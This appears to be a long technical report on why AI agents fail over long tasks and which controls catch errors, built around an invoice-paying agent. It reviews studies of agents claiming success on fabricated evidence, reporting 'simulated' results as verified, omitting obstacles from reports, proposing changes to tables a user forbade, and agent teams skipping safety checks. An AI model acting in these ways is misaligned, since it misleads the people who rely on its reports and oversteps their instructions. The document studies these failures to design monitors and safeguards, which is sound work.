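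The last visible event can be especially misleading when the harness fails. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of them, the people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a simple text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

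### Why the evidence goes unused

Some errors show no sign until many steps later. In one of the coding runs, GPT-5 ran a command at step 2 to enter a repository's folder. The command did not change the folder and produced no output, which the agent took to mean that it had worked. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

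In the failed coding runs, the first visible sign of trouble appeared at a median of about step 16, usually after the point from which the agent never recovered. The median for that point was about step 12. It came a median of one step after the decisive error, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

In many other runs, the agents had evidence of the error but did not use it. Of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 68 (72%) contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

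An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but in none of those runs did the response fully remove the wrong information. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form.

The study can show how repairs fail but not how often they succeed, which limits that last finding. All 95 runs failed, and the origin is by definition an error whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that a response had completely removed could not have been the origin.

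Zhao and colleagues could compare failed runs with 610 successful ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. This suggests that agents differ more in how they use warnings than in how many they receive. It doesn't prove that responding caused the success, since signals may be easier to interpret on easier tasks.

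An agent that responds to an error also has to diagnose it correctly. In 24% of the failed coding runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these repairs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after recovery had become impossible. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Even an agent that diagnoses a problem correctly may not fix it. In *KellyBench* (2026), a betting test, a model wrote three separate critiques of its strategy during one run. Each time, it correctly attributed its losses to a fixed estimate for draws and an overestimate of home advantage, but the models in this test often failed to act on their own findings.

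An agent that cannot recover may also hide the problem. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point where recovery became impossible. The agent's closing message is therefore unreliable in some of the runs where a builder most needs to know what happened.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

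For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues' annotator listed the kinds of control that could have detected the error and acted on what it had affected. The annotator also named the most direct one.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Task contract that fixes goals, limits and authority at the start | 67% | 17 |
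| Checking assumptions against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Policy rules that apply during the run | 32% | 3 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 19% | 4 |
| Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data | 4% | 1 |
| Checkpoint | 1% | 0 |

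An independent judge would have covered the most errors, but recording the source of each claim was most often the direct remedy. A rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked most of the fabrications. Checkpoints rank last because they don't detect errors. Even if something else had found the error, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

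These estimates come from reading the runs, not from running the agents again with the controls in place. A judge with access to the evidence could overlook it, as the agents did, so 74% is probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The ranking also depends on the sample. Separating instructions from data mainly protects against attackers, who had little part in these runs, so its low rank doesn't mean the invoice company can ignore forged notices of new bank details.

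### How a wrong result travels

Longer tasks give an error more chances to spread. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on progressively longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success usually declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply, although success on robot tasks fell steeply from the start. For websites and robots, the researchers made longer tasks by joining independent ones, so part of the decline there follows from the p^n formula, even if no error spreads from one part to the next.

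A model then sorted the failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven overlapping categories. Planning errors, forgotten constraints and lost memory made up a substantial share. Planning errors were especially damaging because they often came early and affected everything after them. On a trial set of 40 runs, the model's labels matched one human annotator's more closely (a kappa of 0.84) than two human annotators' labels matched each other (0.61). The categories are therefore harder to tell apart than the higher figure suggests.

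*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that builds a database table early in a run and mistakenly includes deleted records. Every later analysis uses the table, so the results are inflated. In another example, the user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, but the agent later proposes changing them during a cleanup step, even though the instruction is still in the model's input.

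Errors of the first kind are common. The agents kept and reused something wrong in 74 of the 95 runs described earlier. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sessions of data analysis, attributes between 52% and 69% of failures to problems specific to long runs, depending on the model. In the largest group, a step is correct in itself but uses a wrong result from an earlier step. A check that looks only at the current step would pass it, as it would pass the invoice agent's payment step, which pays exactly the amount in the working record.

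*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single wrong value can persist through a long run. In its experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger without writing out any reasoning and numbered each record as it went. Without interference, it made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and did not correct itself. When Serval put the true count before each new message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The experiment does not show whether a single reminder would be enough.

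The reminders worked because they came from outside and were always right. For example, the invoice agent could use the bank's records, instead of its own last message, to find the number of payments made so far.

Starting a new run for each invoice stops errors from carrying over through the model's input, but not through stored memory. If the agent saves a note that the German supplier's bills can reach €184,000, next month's check against past bills will accept the same misreading as normal. Summaries carry a similar risk. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified", which removes the reason to look again.

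### Self-conditioning

Serval's model repeated one old mistake, whereas in self-conditioning, old mistakes in a model's input make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning with their running-sum task. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100, again without penalising the model for a wrong earlier total.

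With a completely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long input alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under the same conditions. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for these large models, so greater size largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning.

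Errors likely persist in a long run because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way. After a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a more probable continuation.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right result, may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. Second, the harness removed the reasoning of earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

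The experiment does not separate these explanations, but another result supports the second. Models that didn't reason also kept going for longer when they saw only their most recent turns. This worked because a running sum needs only the last total, but few real tasks can be continued from so little information. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped less. Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of room in their input, while the Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes while rechecking.

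All of these models date from 2025, and later tests suggest that reasoning protects models less than the running sum implied. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with one or two wrong attempts, and told them to check the attempts before solving the problem. The table shows accuracy on ten difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each.

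| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |

The strongest models lost little here, although GPT-5 dropped by about six percentage points on two other sets of problems. Qwen3-32B lost more than half its accuracy, even though it belongs to the family that resisted self-conditioning in the running-sum task. The results may differ because a model can ignore old totals while it adds the next number, but it has to read a wrong attempt to verify it. An agent that debugs its own work also has to read its wrong attempts. In further tests, Cheng and colleagues told the models that the attempt was wrong, and accuracy still fell on most tasks.

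Repeated errors make this worse. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed five wrong answers in the earlier turns of a conversation with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on coding problems fell by an average of 36%. Each model had failed these problems on its first try, so the drop may be smaller on easier work. In three small open models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

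None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which may well be more resistant. A builder can test this by inserting known mistakes into an agent's history and comparing its later steps with those of a run with a clean history.

### What to log so that an origin can be found

A failed attempt can do harm if it stays in the model's input, but it can also be essential for finding out what went wrong. The harness should therefore keep a separate log, so that it can remove failed attempts from the input without deleting them from the log.

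The log should contain the exact input to the model at every step. Without it, nobody can tell whether the agent failed to use a piece of evidence, such as the German supplier's usual amounts, or the harness failed to supply it, and these faults need different repairs.

Wang and colleagues recommend recording, for each stored fact, the version of its source, the time of the observation, how certain the fact is and which conclusions depend on it. An investigator could then trace the €184,000 payment back to the amount in the working record, and from there to the text "1840,00" and the harness's instruction about commas. If the company discovers a wrong exchange rate, it can also use these records to list every payment that used that rate.

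The original request, its requirements, the agent's permissions and each change of plan also belong in the log. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model identified 18% of such cases when it knew only the task's name and 29% when it also had the main requirements. For errors that came from ignoring a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. The model still missed most failures, but an investigator without the requirements would be at a similar disadvantage.

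After each action, the harness should record the resulting state of the outside system as well as the agent's account of it. Recording the current folder after each command would have exposed the website error at step 2. In the Alex Turner run, recording the account's name before and after the change would have shown both the unauthorised edit and the name somebody had to restore. The harness should also log its own behaviour, including provider errors, retries, any material it cut from the input and any answer it generated itself.

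Successful runs are worth keeping too. *Error Trace Regression* describes a method that compares the steps of a failed run with a reference set of healthy runs. On three agent benchmarks, it had a sensitivity of 0.81 for identifying the step where the trouble began, compared with 0.23 for a method that used only the final outcome. If the invoice company saved only its failed runs, it would have no reference set, and it couldn't tell whether a warning the agent ignored before a bad payment was unusual or one it ignores every night.

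## Giving the agent feedback it can act on

When the invoice agent pays a supplier, it sends a request to the bank, and the bank's software replies "accepted". That reply may mean only that the request was in the right format. If the supplier has closed its account, the bank rejects the transfer an hour later. If the agent has already recorded the invoice as paid because of the reply, the company's books show a payment that never happened.

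An agent that assumes its action worked is operating in an open loop. In a closed loop, the agent asks the bank for the status of the transfer and records the payment only if the status matches what it intended. If it doesn't match, the agent can look up the reason or leave the invoice for the morning. Somebody has to build each of these checks into the overnight batch, whereas the clerk made many of them without planning to, just by looking at the screen.

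### How errors grow without feedback

Part of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of what an expert did in each situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, begin with a bound from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

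program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T, the number of steps, because a first mistake can happen at any step and can lead to more mistakes at each step after it. For example, a program that learned to steer from a good driver has no training examples from the edge of the road, so nothing in its training shows how to get back if it drifts there. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound allows up to 10 extra mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps.

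In many tasks, mistakes accumulate more slowly than this, but in some they accumulate almost as fast as the bound allows. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own output. At the same 0.1% error rate, it would average about 0.05 mistakes in 10 steps and 4.7 in 100, so a sequence ten times as long would contain more than 80 times as many mistakes.

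The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), trains the program on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The program first learns from the expert's recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the expert marks the right action for every situation it reached, including the bad ones. The program learns again from all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a constant, the extra cost is then at most

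uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

This growth is linear only if u stays about the same as tasks get longer, as it does when an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The result also requires an expert who can label every situation, enough rounds of training (roughly in proportion to u × T), and a type of program that can imitate the expert well.

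A misread invoice is easy to correct before the payment but may be impossible to correct afterwards, so an early check keeps u small. Without any check, even an expert couldn't recover, because they wouldn't know about the mistake. Language models learn partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement on their own attempts, so the squared bound is more a warning about long tasks than a prediction for a particular agent.

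Developers now train language-model agents on their own mistakes too. For *ReflectPO* (2026), Li and Cai ran the small model Qwen3-8B on two tests of multi-step tool use. According to a judge model, 19% of the agent's steps contained errors, and the agent later recovered from only 19% of those errors. Li and Cai then took runs that had gone wrong, restored a saved state, added a hint from a stronger model and let the agent continue. They trained the agent on these recoveries with the hints removed. Its average score rose from 39.6 to 45.4 out of 100, compared with 41.3 for one common form of reinforcement learning. But the share of errors it recovered from was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with that method. Companies that buy their models usually can't retrain them, so they have to supply feedback while the agent runs.

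### The state of the environment

A verifier is anything that checks an agent's work, and it is weaker the more its result depends on the agent's own beliefs. The strongest verifier is therefore the state of the environment. A bank's ledger, for example, shows which payments were made regardless of what the agent believes. Checking it catches payments that failed, went out twice or reached the wrong account. This requires an extra request for each action, access to the bank's records, and sometimes a wait, because a transfer may not settle until the next day.

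The ledger doesn't show whether a payment was right. If the agent pays the German supplier €184,000, the bank will confirm that €184,000 has arrived, even if the agent should have paid a different amount.

The agent also has to read the state through a tool, which may fail. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it silently returned a wrong value in the right format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected silent faults, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault. Models that reasoned first changed their plans more often but noticed fewer faults, and they recovered no more often. Prompting the agents to check after every call didn't eliminate the difference between reported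 and silent faults.

Instructions alone are therefore a weak remedy for silent faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives the example of truncated results, which come with no error message for the agent to reflect on. Suppose the bank's list of the night's payments stops after 50 of its 100 rows. The agent sees 50 valid rows, concludes that the other 50 suppliers are unpaid, and pays them again. The harness could prevent this by comparing the number of rows with the total the bank reports separately.

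### Tests

That comparison is a test, which checks a result against an expectation that somebody wrote down beforehand. For invoices, a program can check that the items add up to the total and that the total is no more than ten times the supplier's previous highest bill. The second test would stop the €184,000 payment. International bank account numbers contain two check digits, so a program can also detect most typing errors in them. This check would not catch a fraudster's account number, because that number is valid.

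Tests take almost no effort to run, but somebody has to think of them, and they miss problems nobody foresaw. Coding agents can write their own tests, which saves that work but makes the tests much less independent of the code they check. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, it can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test.

*FeatureArc* (2026) measured how reliable these home-made tests are. Coding agents extended a program in stages, and hidden tests scored each stage. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden ones. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. The agents usually built on the defective code without rechecking it, and in 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, they never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 tested about as much after a failed stage (15.0% of its tool calls) as after a successful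 one (15.3%). A builder should keep at least some tests that the agent can't write or edit.

### Rules on where a fact came from

A harness can refuse to store a fact unless the agent names the document or tool output that contains it. The harness then searches that source for the fact. This catches invented facts, such as a note that somebody phoned a supplier to confirm new bank details when the log contains no call. The search requires no judgement about whether the fact is plausible. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* similarly bases decisions about recovery on what the tools returned rather than on the agent's own reflections.

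Most of the extra work is bookkeeping. A total or a converted currency amount doesn't appear in any document, so the harness must also store the calculation and each of its inputs. A summary of ten documents is even harder to check because no simple search can confirm it.

A rule that checks whether a value appears in the source can still approve a wrong value. The source itself may be false, such as a forged letter containing a fraudster's account number. The matching may also be too lenient. Many programs ignore punctuation when they compare numbers, so if an agent misread "1840,00" in an invoice as 184000, the rule would find a match and approve the error.

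### A second model and the agent's own review

A second model can judge questions that no written rule covers, such as whether a letter looks forged or whether "mixed pallets, May" describes the same goods as an open order. Having it review every step roughly doubles the number of model calls, and it raises some false alarms. It can also miss the same errors as the first model, especially if both are the same model with the same input. The harness should show it the original documents, since a reviewer that sees only the agent's summary can check little more than whether the summary is consistent.

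A second opinion also helps because models are worse at finding their own errors than those of others. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, built ReflecTool-Bench from 968 conversations in which an assistant uses tools, inserting mistakes by both the user and the assistant. They had 12 models diagnose errors in conversations between other parties, then detect and repair errors in their own earlier tool use. Performance dropped sharply on the second task. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's.

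The comparison isn't quite even, since the second task includes repair and the first requires only a diagnosis. Still, it suggests an easy test in which a builder starts a fresh run, presents the agent's work as somebody else's, and sees whether the agent finds more errors. Liu and colleagues do not report how much of the gap this would close.

Having the agent review its own work is the easiest check to add and the weakest. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write valid items for a scientific test, criticise their work and revise it. The first attempts averaged about one valid item, and revision improved them only modestly. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the rest. These models are more than a year old, so scores have probably improved, but newer agents in FeatureArc still overlooked nearly all of their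 earlier failures.

The two models in *BenchTrace* (2026) misjudged whether a run had gone wrong in only 6% of cases, but they were asked directly, while an agent in the middle of a job has to think of asking itself. The models had much more trouble identifying where and why the failure occurred. A model that picks the wrong place then diagnoses the wrong failure, and acting on that diagnosis can make its later work worse. Direct questions at fixed points may therefore help an agent notice trouble, but the repair should be based on stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation. In terms of the repair formula, self-review may raise the share of errors detected without raising the share repaired by much.

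A person can also verify the agent's work, at a price that only some steps justify.

### Voting on every step

A model that makes occasional random errors can also check itself by answering the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

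They first divided the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model covers a single move. The model receives only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which become part of the input for the next call. Because the input leaves out the long history of earlier moves, there is little room for self-conditioning.

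The system then votes on each move. It collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, the chance of a perfect result is the accuracy per step raised to the power s. The table shows this chance for a night of invoices at 99% accuracy per step and for the puzzle at 99.9%.

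| Required lead (k) | 500 invoice steps | 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

If one answer costs c, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately

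c × s × k / (2p − 1)

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by one with probability p and reduces it by one otherwise. The lead therefore grows by an average of 2p − 1 per vote and takes about k / (2p − 1) votes to reach k. With a required lead of three, the invoice agent makes about 1,530 calls a night instead of 500. As p approaches one half, the number of calls rises without limit.

If the model takes m steps before each vote, the formula also divides by p^(m−1). Two answers count as the same vote only if all their steps match, which quickly becomes rare as answers get longer. At 99% accuracy per step and with the same k, voting on blocks of 100 steps would take 2.7 times as much computation as voting on single steps, and voting once on all 500 steps would take about 150 times as much.

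Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used the formula to compare the cost of several models. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, was by far the cheapest of the commercial models. Even an error-free reasoning model with a higher price per token would have cost more over a million moves. The open model GPT-OSS-20B had a lower projected cost, but they chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one that ran the open model. They set k to 3. The error rate jumped from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens (words or parts of words), which suggests that a long answer was a sign the model had gone wrong. They therefore threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens, along with those in the wrong format. If a share v of answers passes this filter, the cost is multiplied by 1/v. The system solved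 the whole puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The method needs a known plan and steps small enough that the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. In the experiment, every call included a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues describe promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also had to work out how to divide the task. Whether most real work can be divided into such small steps is an open question.

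Voting also works only if errors differ from one answer to the next. In two separate trials on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never failed at the same move twice. But a model may misread a decimal comma the same way almost every time. If it reads "1840,00" correctly only one time in ten, a vote that requires a lead of three would choose the right amount about once in 730 attempts. The wrong amount would often win unanimously, which would look reassuring. Using different models or rewording the question might make the errors vary. More votes also can't supply missing facts, such as the warehouse's phone order.

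Voting, where the agent repeats a step and keeps the most common result, suits the invoice agent's reading and matching. It has to happen before the payment, because repeating the payment would pay the supplier more than once.

### When feedback is slow or unclear

An agent can confirm whether a payment arrived, but it may not learn whether it was right to dispute a bill until the supplier renews its contract or goes elsewhere. Developers face the same difficulty in training, since reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score code in seconds, but it may take months to judge the value of a new research direction.

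The November update from Kinniment and colleagues at METR included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's *June 2026 progress report* had found a similar contrast inside AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

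Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this kind of argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. In one of his examples, which is close to METR's philosophy task, experts scored more than a thousand conceptual arguments and models tried to match their scores. The models have improved steadily for three years and would reach the experts' level in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. On a demanding legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such work, and that ordinary training methods still apply to it but take longer.

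METR and Todd can both be right, because METR's two results describe how well agents perform and Todd describes how fast they are improving. Someone who has to decide whether to approve an agent this month needs to know how well it performs now. Going from zero to a 16% success rate is impressive growth, but 16% is too low to leave an agent alone with a legal case. Todd's evidence also shows that hard-to-check work can have verifiers, though they are expensive, since experts had to score all those arguments.

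### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

An agent's final message is also feedback, for the person or program that acts on it next. If the agent leaves out an obstacle it met, they don't get the feedback they need, even if the agent did. For example, the invoice agent might find that the file of purchase orders is missing, pay from the invoices alone, and report that it has processed all 100. The report is true, but the accounts department won't learn from it that the payments weren't checked against purchase orders.

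The harness can report obstacles without relying on the model. It already handles every tool call, so it can attach a list of failed calls, missing files and skipped checks to the agent's message. This only covers obstacles that the tools report as failures, so it would miss a case where a tool returned a truncated list without an error.

### Why agents in a team check less

Companies often split a job among several agents, and this can weaken checking even if each agent is well behaved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both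 goals on the given data, so the agents had to choose between them.

Each team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who could not contact one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing one agent, or a team on another job, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will perform.

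Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why people in a crowd often fail to help someone. Each agent in a team works on its own part and is less likely to test the whole program. An agent that does see a dangerous result is more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Developers train models to stay within their assignments, which is often sensible, but here no agent's assignment included the safety of the whole program.

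To test this explanation, the researchers recorded whether any agent in a run tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours could explain. The table gives their results for the sepsis task, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Part explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
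|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. The manager wrote the document, a statement of safety requirements, before dividing the work. It hardly affected how much the agents tested, so it probably helped by making each of them more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks. The benefit of a group chat was too uncertain to count on. Having another agent review each part did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewer was told to consider the safety of the whole system.

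The evidence for the mechanism is good on the sepsis task and weaker elsewhere. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled the behaviours was shown how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. All the agents were Claude models. The study also treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, and a hospital might choose a different balance.

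The invoice company could have the same problem if it gave each of the five steps to a separate agent. The paying agent would rely on the record and the recording agent on the payments, so both could do their jobs and still miss an error. The evidence from Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that adding a reviewer for each step would not fix this reliably. The company would do better to make one agent responsible for comparing the night's payments with the invoices and the bank's ledger, and to let it hold the batch.

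## Making the agent's actions recoverable

Some checks find an error only after the agent has acted on it. When the clerk found a duplicate payment, a phone call to the supplier was enough to arrange a refund. Nobody is there to make that call when the batch runs at two in the morning, so the company has to prepare a way to undo each kind of action beforehand, though some actions can't be undone.

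### What each kind of action needs in advance

The invoice agent's actions fall into four classes. A read-only action changes nothing. The system can undo a reversible action and restore exactly what was there before. Some actions allow only compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, as a refund offsets a payment. An irreversible action has effects that nothing can offset.

| Class | Examples for the invoice agent | Needed before the action |
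|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read an invoice, look up an order, check an amount, ask the bank for a status | A tool that really can't change anything |
| Reversible | Record a payment, mark an order as closed | A copy of the old state, kept where the agent can't delete it |
| Open to compensation | Pay a genuine supplier | Protection against paying twice, a written refund procedure, and a link from the payment to the invoice |
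| Irreversible | Pay a fraudster, email confidential prices to the wrong company, delete the only copy of an invoice | A last check against the original documents, and a person's approval if the damage could be large |

The agent uses the same tool to pay a genuine supplier and a fraudster, and it can't always tell them apart. The company should therefore treat any payment to a new or changed account as irreversible, even though most of these payments will be legitimate.

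Designers can also make an action easier to cancel or undo. A tool that moves files to a holding folder for 60 days is safer than one that deletes them. If the agent schedules its payments for nine in the morning instead of sending them at once, the company can cancel any of them until then. The delay matters little for a bill due in a month, but it wouldn't suit an agent that has to respond within seconds.

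### Errors in steps that change something

Reading, matching and checking make up 300 of the batch's 500 steps and change nothing outside the agent. The other 200 are payments and bookkeeping entries. Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues asked in *SABER* (2026) whether all actions contribute equally to failure. They examined runs from τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which it repairs software. They looked for the earliest action that turned a success into a failure, and used a regression to estimate how much each wrong action lowered the odds of success.

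Each additional wrong action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on shop tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, a 92% cut in the odds leaves a 24% chance. Wrong actions that changed nothing had little or no effect.

This result is partly due to τ-Bench scoring a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, since a wrong refund changes the database but an unnecessary search doesn't. Reading errors can still cause harm. When the agent misreads "1840,00", it was right to open the invoice, and the mistake shows up in its actions only when it requests a payment of €184,000. Just before the payment is therefore a good time for a check, provided that the check goes back to the original invoice.

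Cuadron Lafuente and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea. It verifies steps that change the environment, prompts the model to reflect before taking them, and clears old material from the model's input. With the safeguard, a Qwen3 reasoning model's success rate rose by 28% on airline tasks, 11% on shop tasks and 7% on software repair, relative to its earlier rate. The two gains reported for Claude were 9% and 7%. These gains come from all three measures together, so they don't show how much verification alone contributed. For the invoice company, checking only the payments would mean 100 extra checks a night instead of 500.

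### When a payment request times out

Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay the German supplier €1,840, and the connection closes after 30 seconds without a reply. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing the request. The agent receives the same timeout message in all three cases. If it retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may get nothing.

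In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) put agents in this position thousands of times. The agents used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, while Li's software made chosen requests go wrong. A ledger hidden from the agents recorded every action the services carried out. The table shows how often an action happened more than once, although every task included an instruction to do everything exactly once.

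| What happened to the original request | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but reported a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The service acted 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The leading models available in September 2026 handle a lost reply well because they check whether the request went through before retrying. This check fails when the first request is still on its way, because the agent finds no payment in the bank's records and sends a new request, and then both go through. GPT-6 Astra did best here, with duplicates in 25% of cases. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

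Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose the payment request times out on two nights. On Monday the bank never received it, so the agent must resend it to finish the job, and does so within an hour. On Tuesday the request is stuck in a queue, and the bank will carry it out after two hours. During the first hour the bank's records look the same on both nights, so an agent that relies on them will also resend the request on Tuesday, and the bank will pay the supplier twice.

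If the bank guaranteed a maximum processing time, the agent could wait that long, plus any delay in updating the records, and then check them. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of Li's runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

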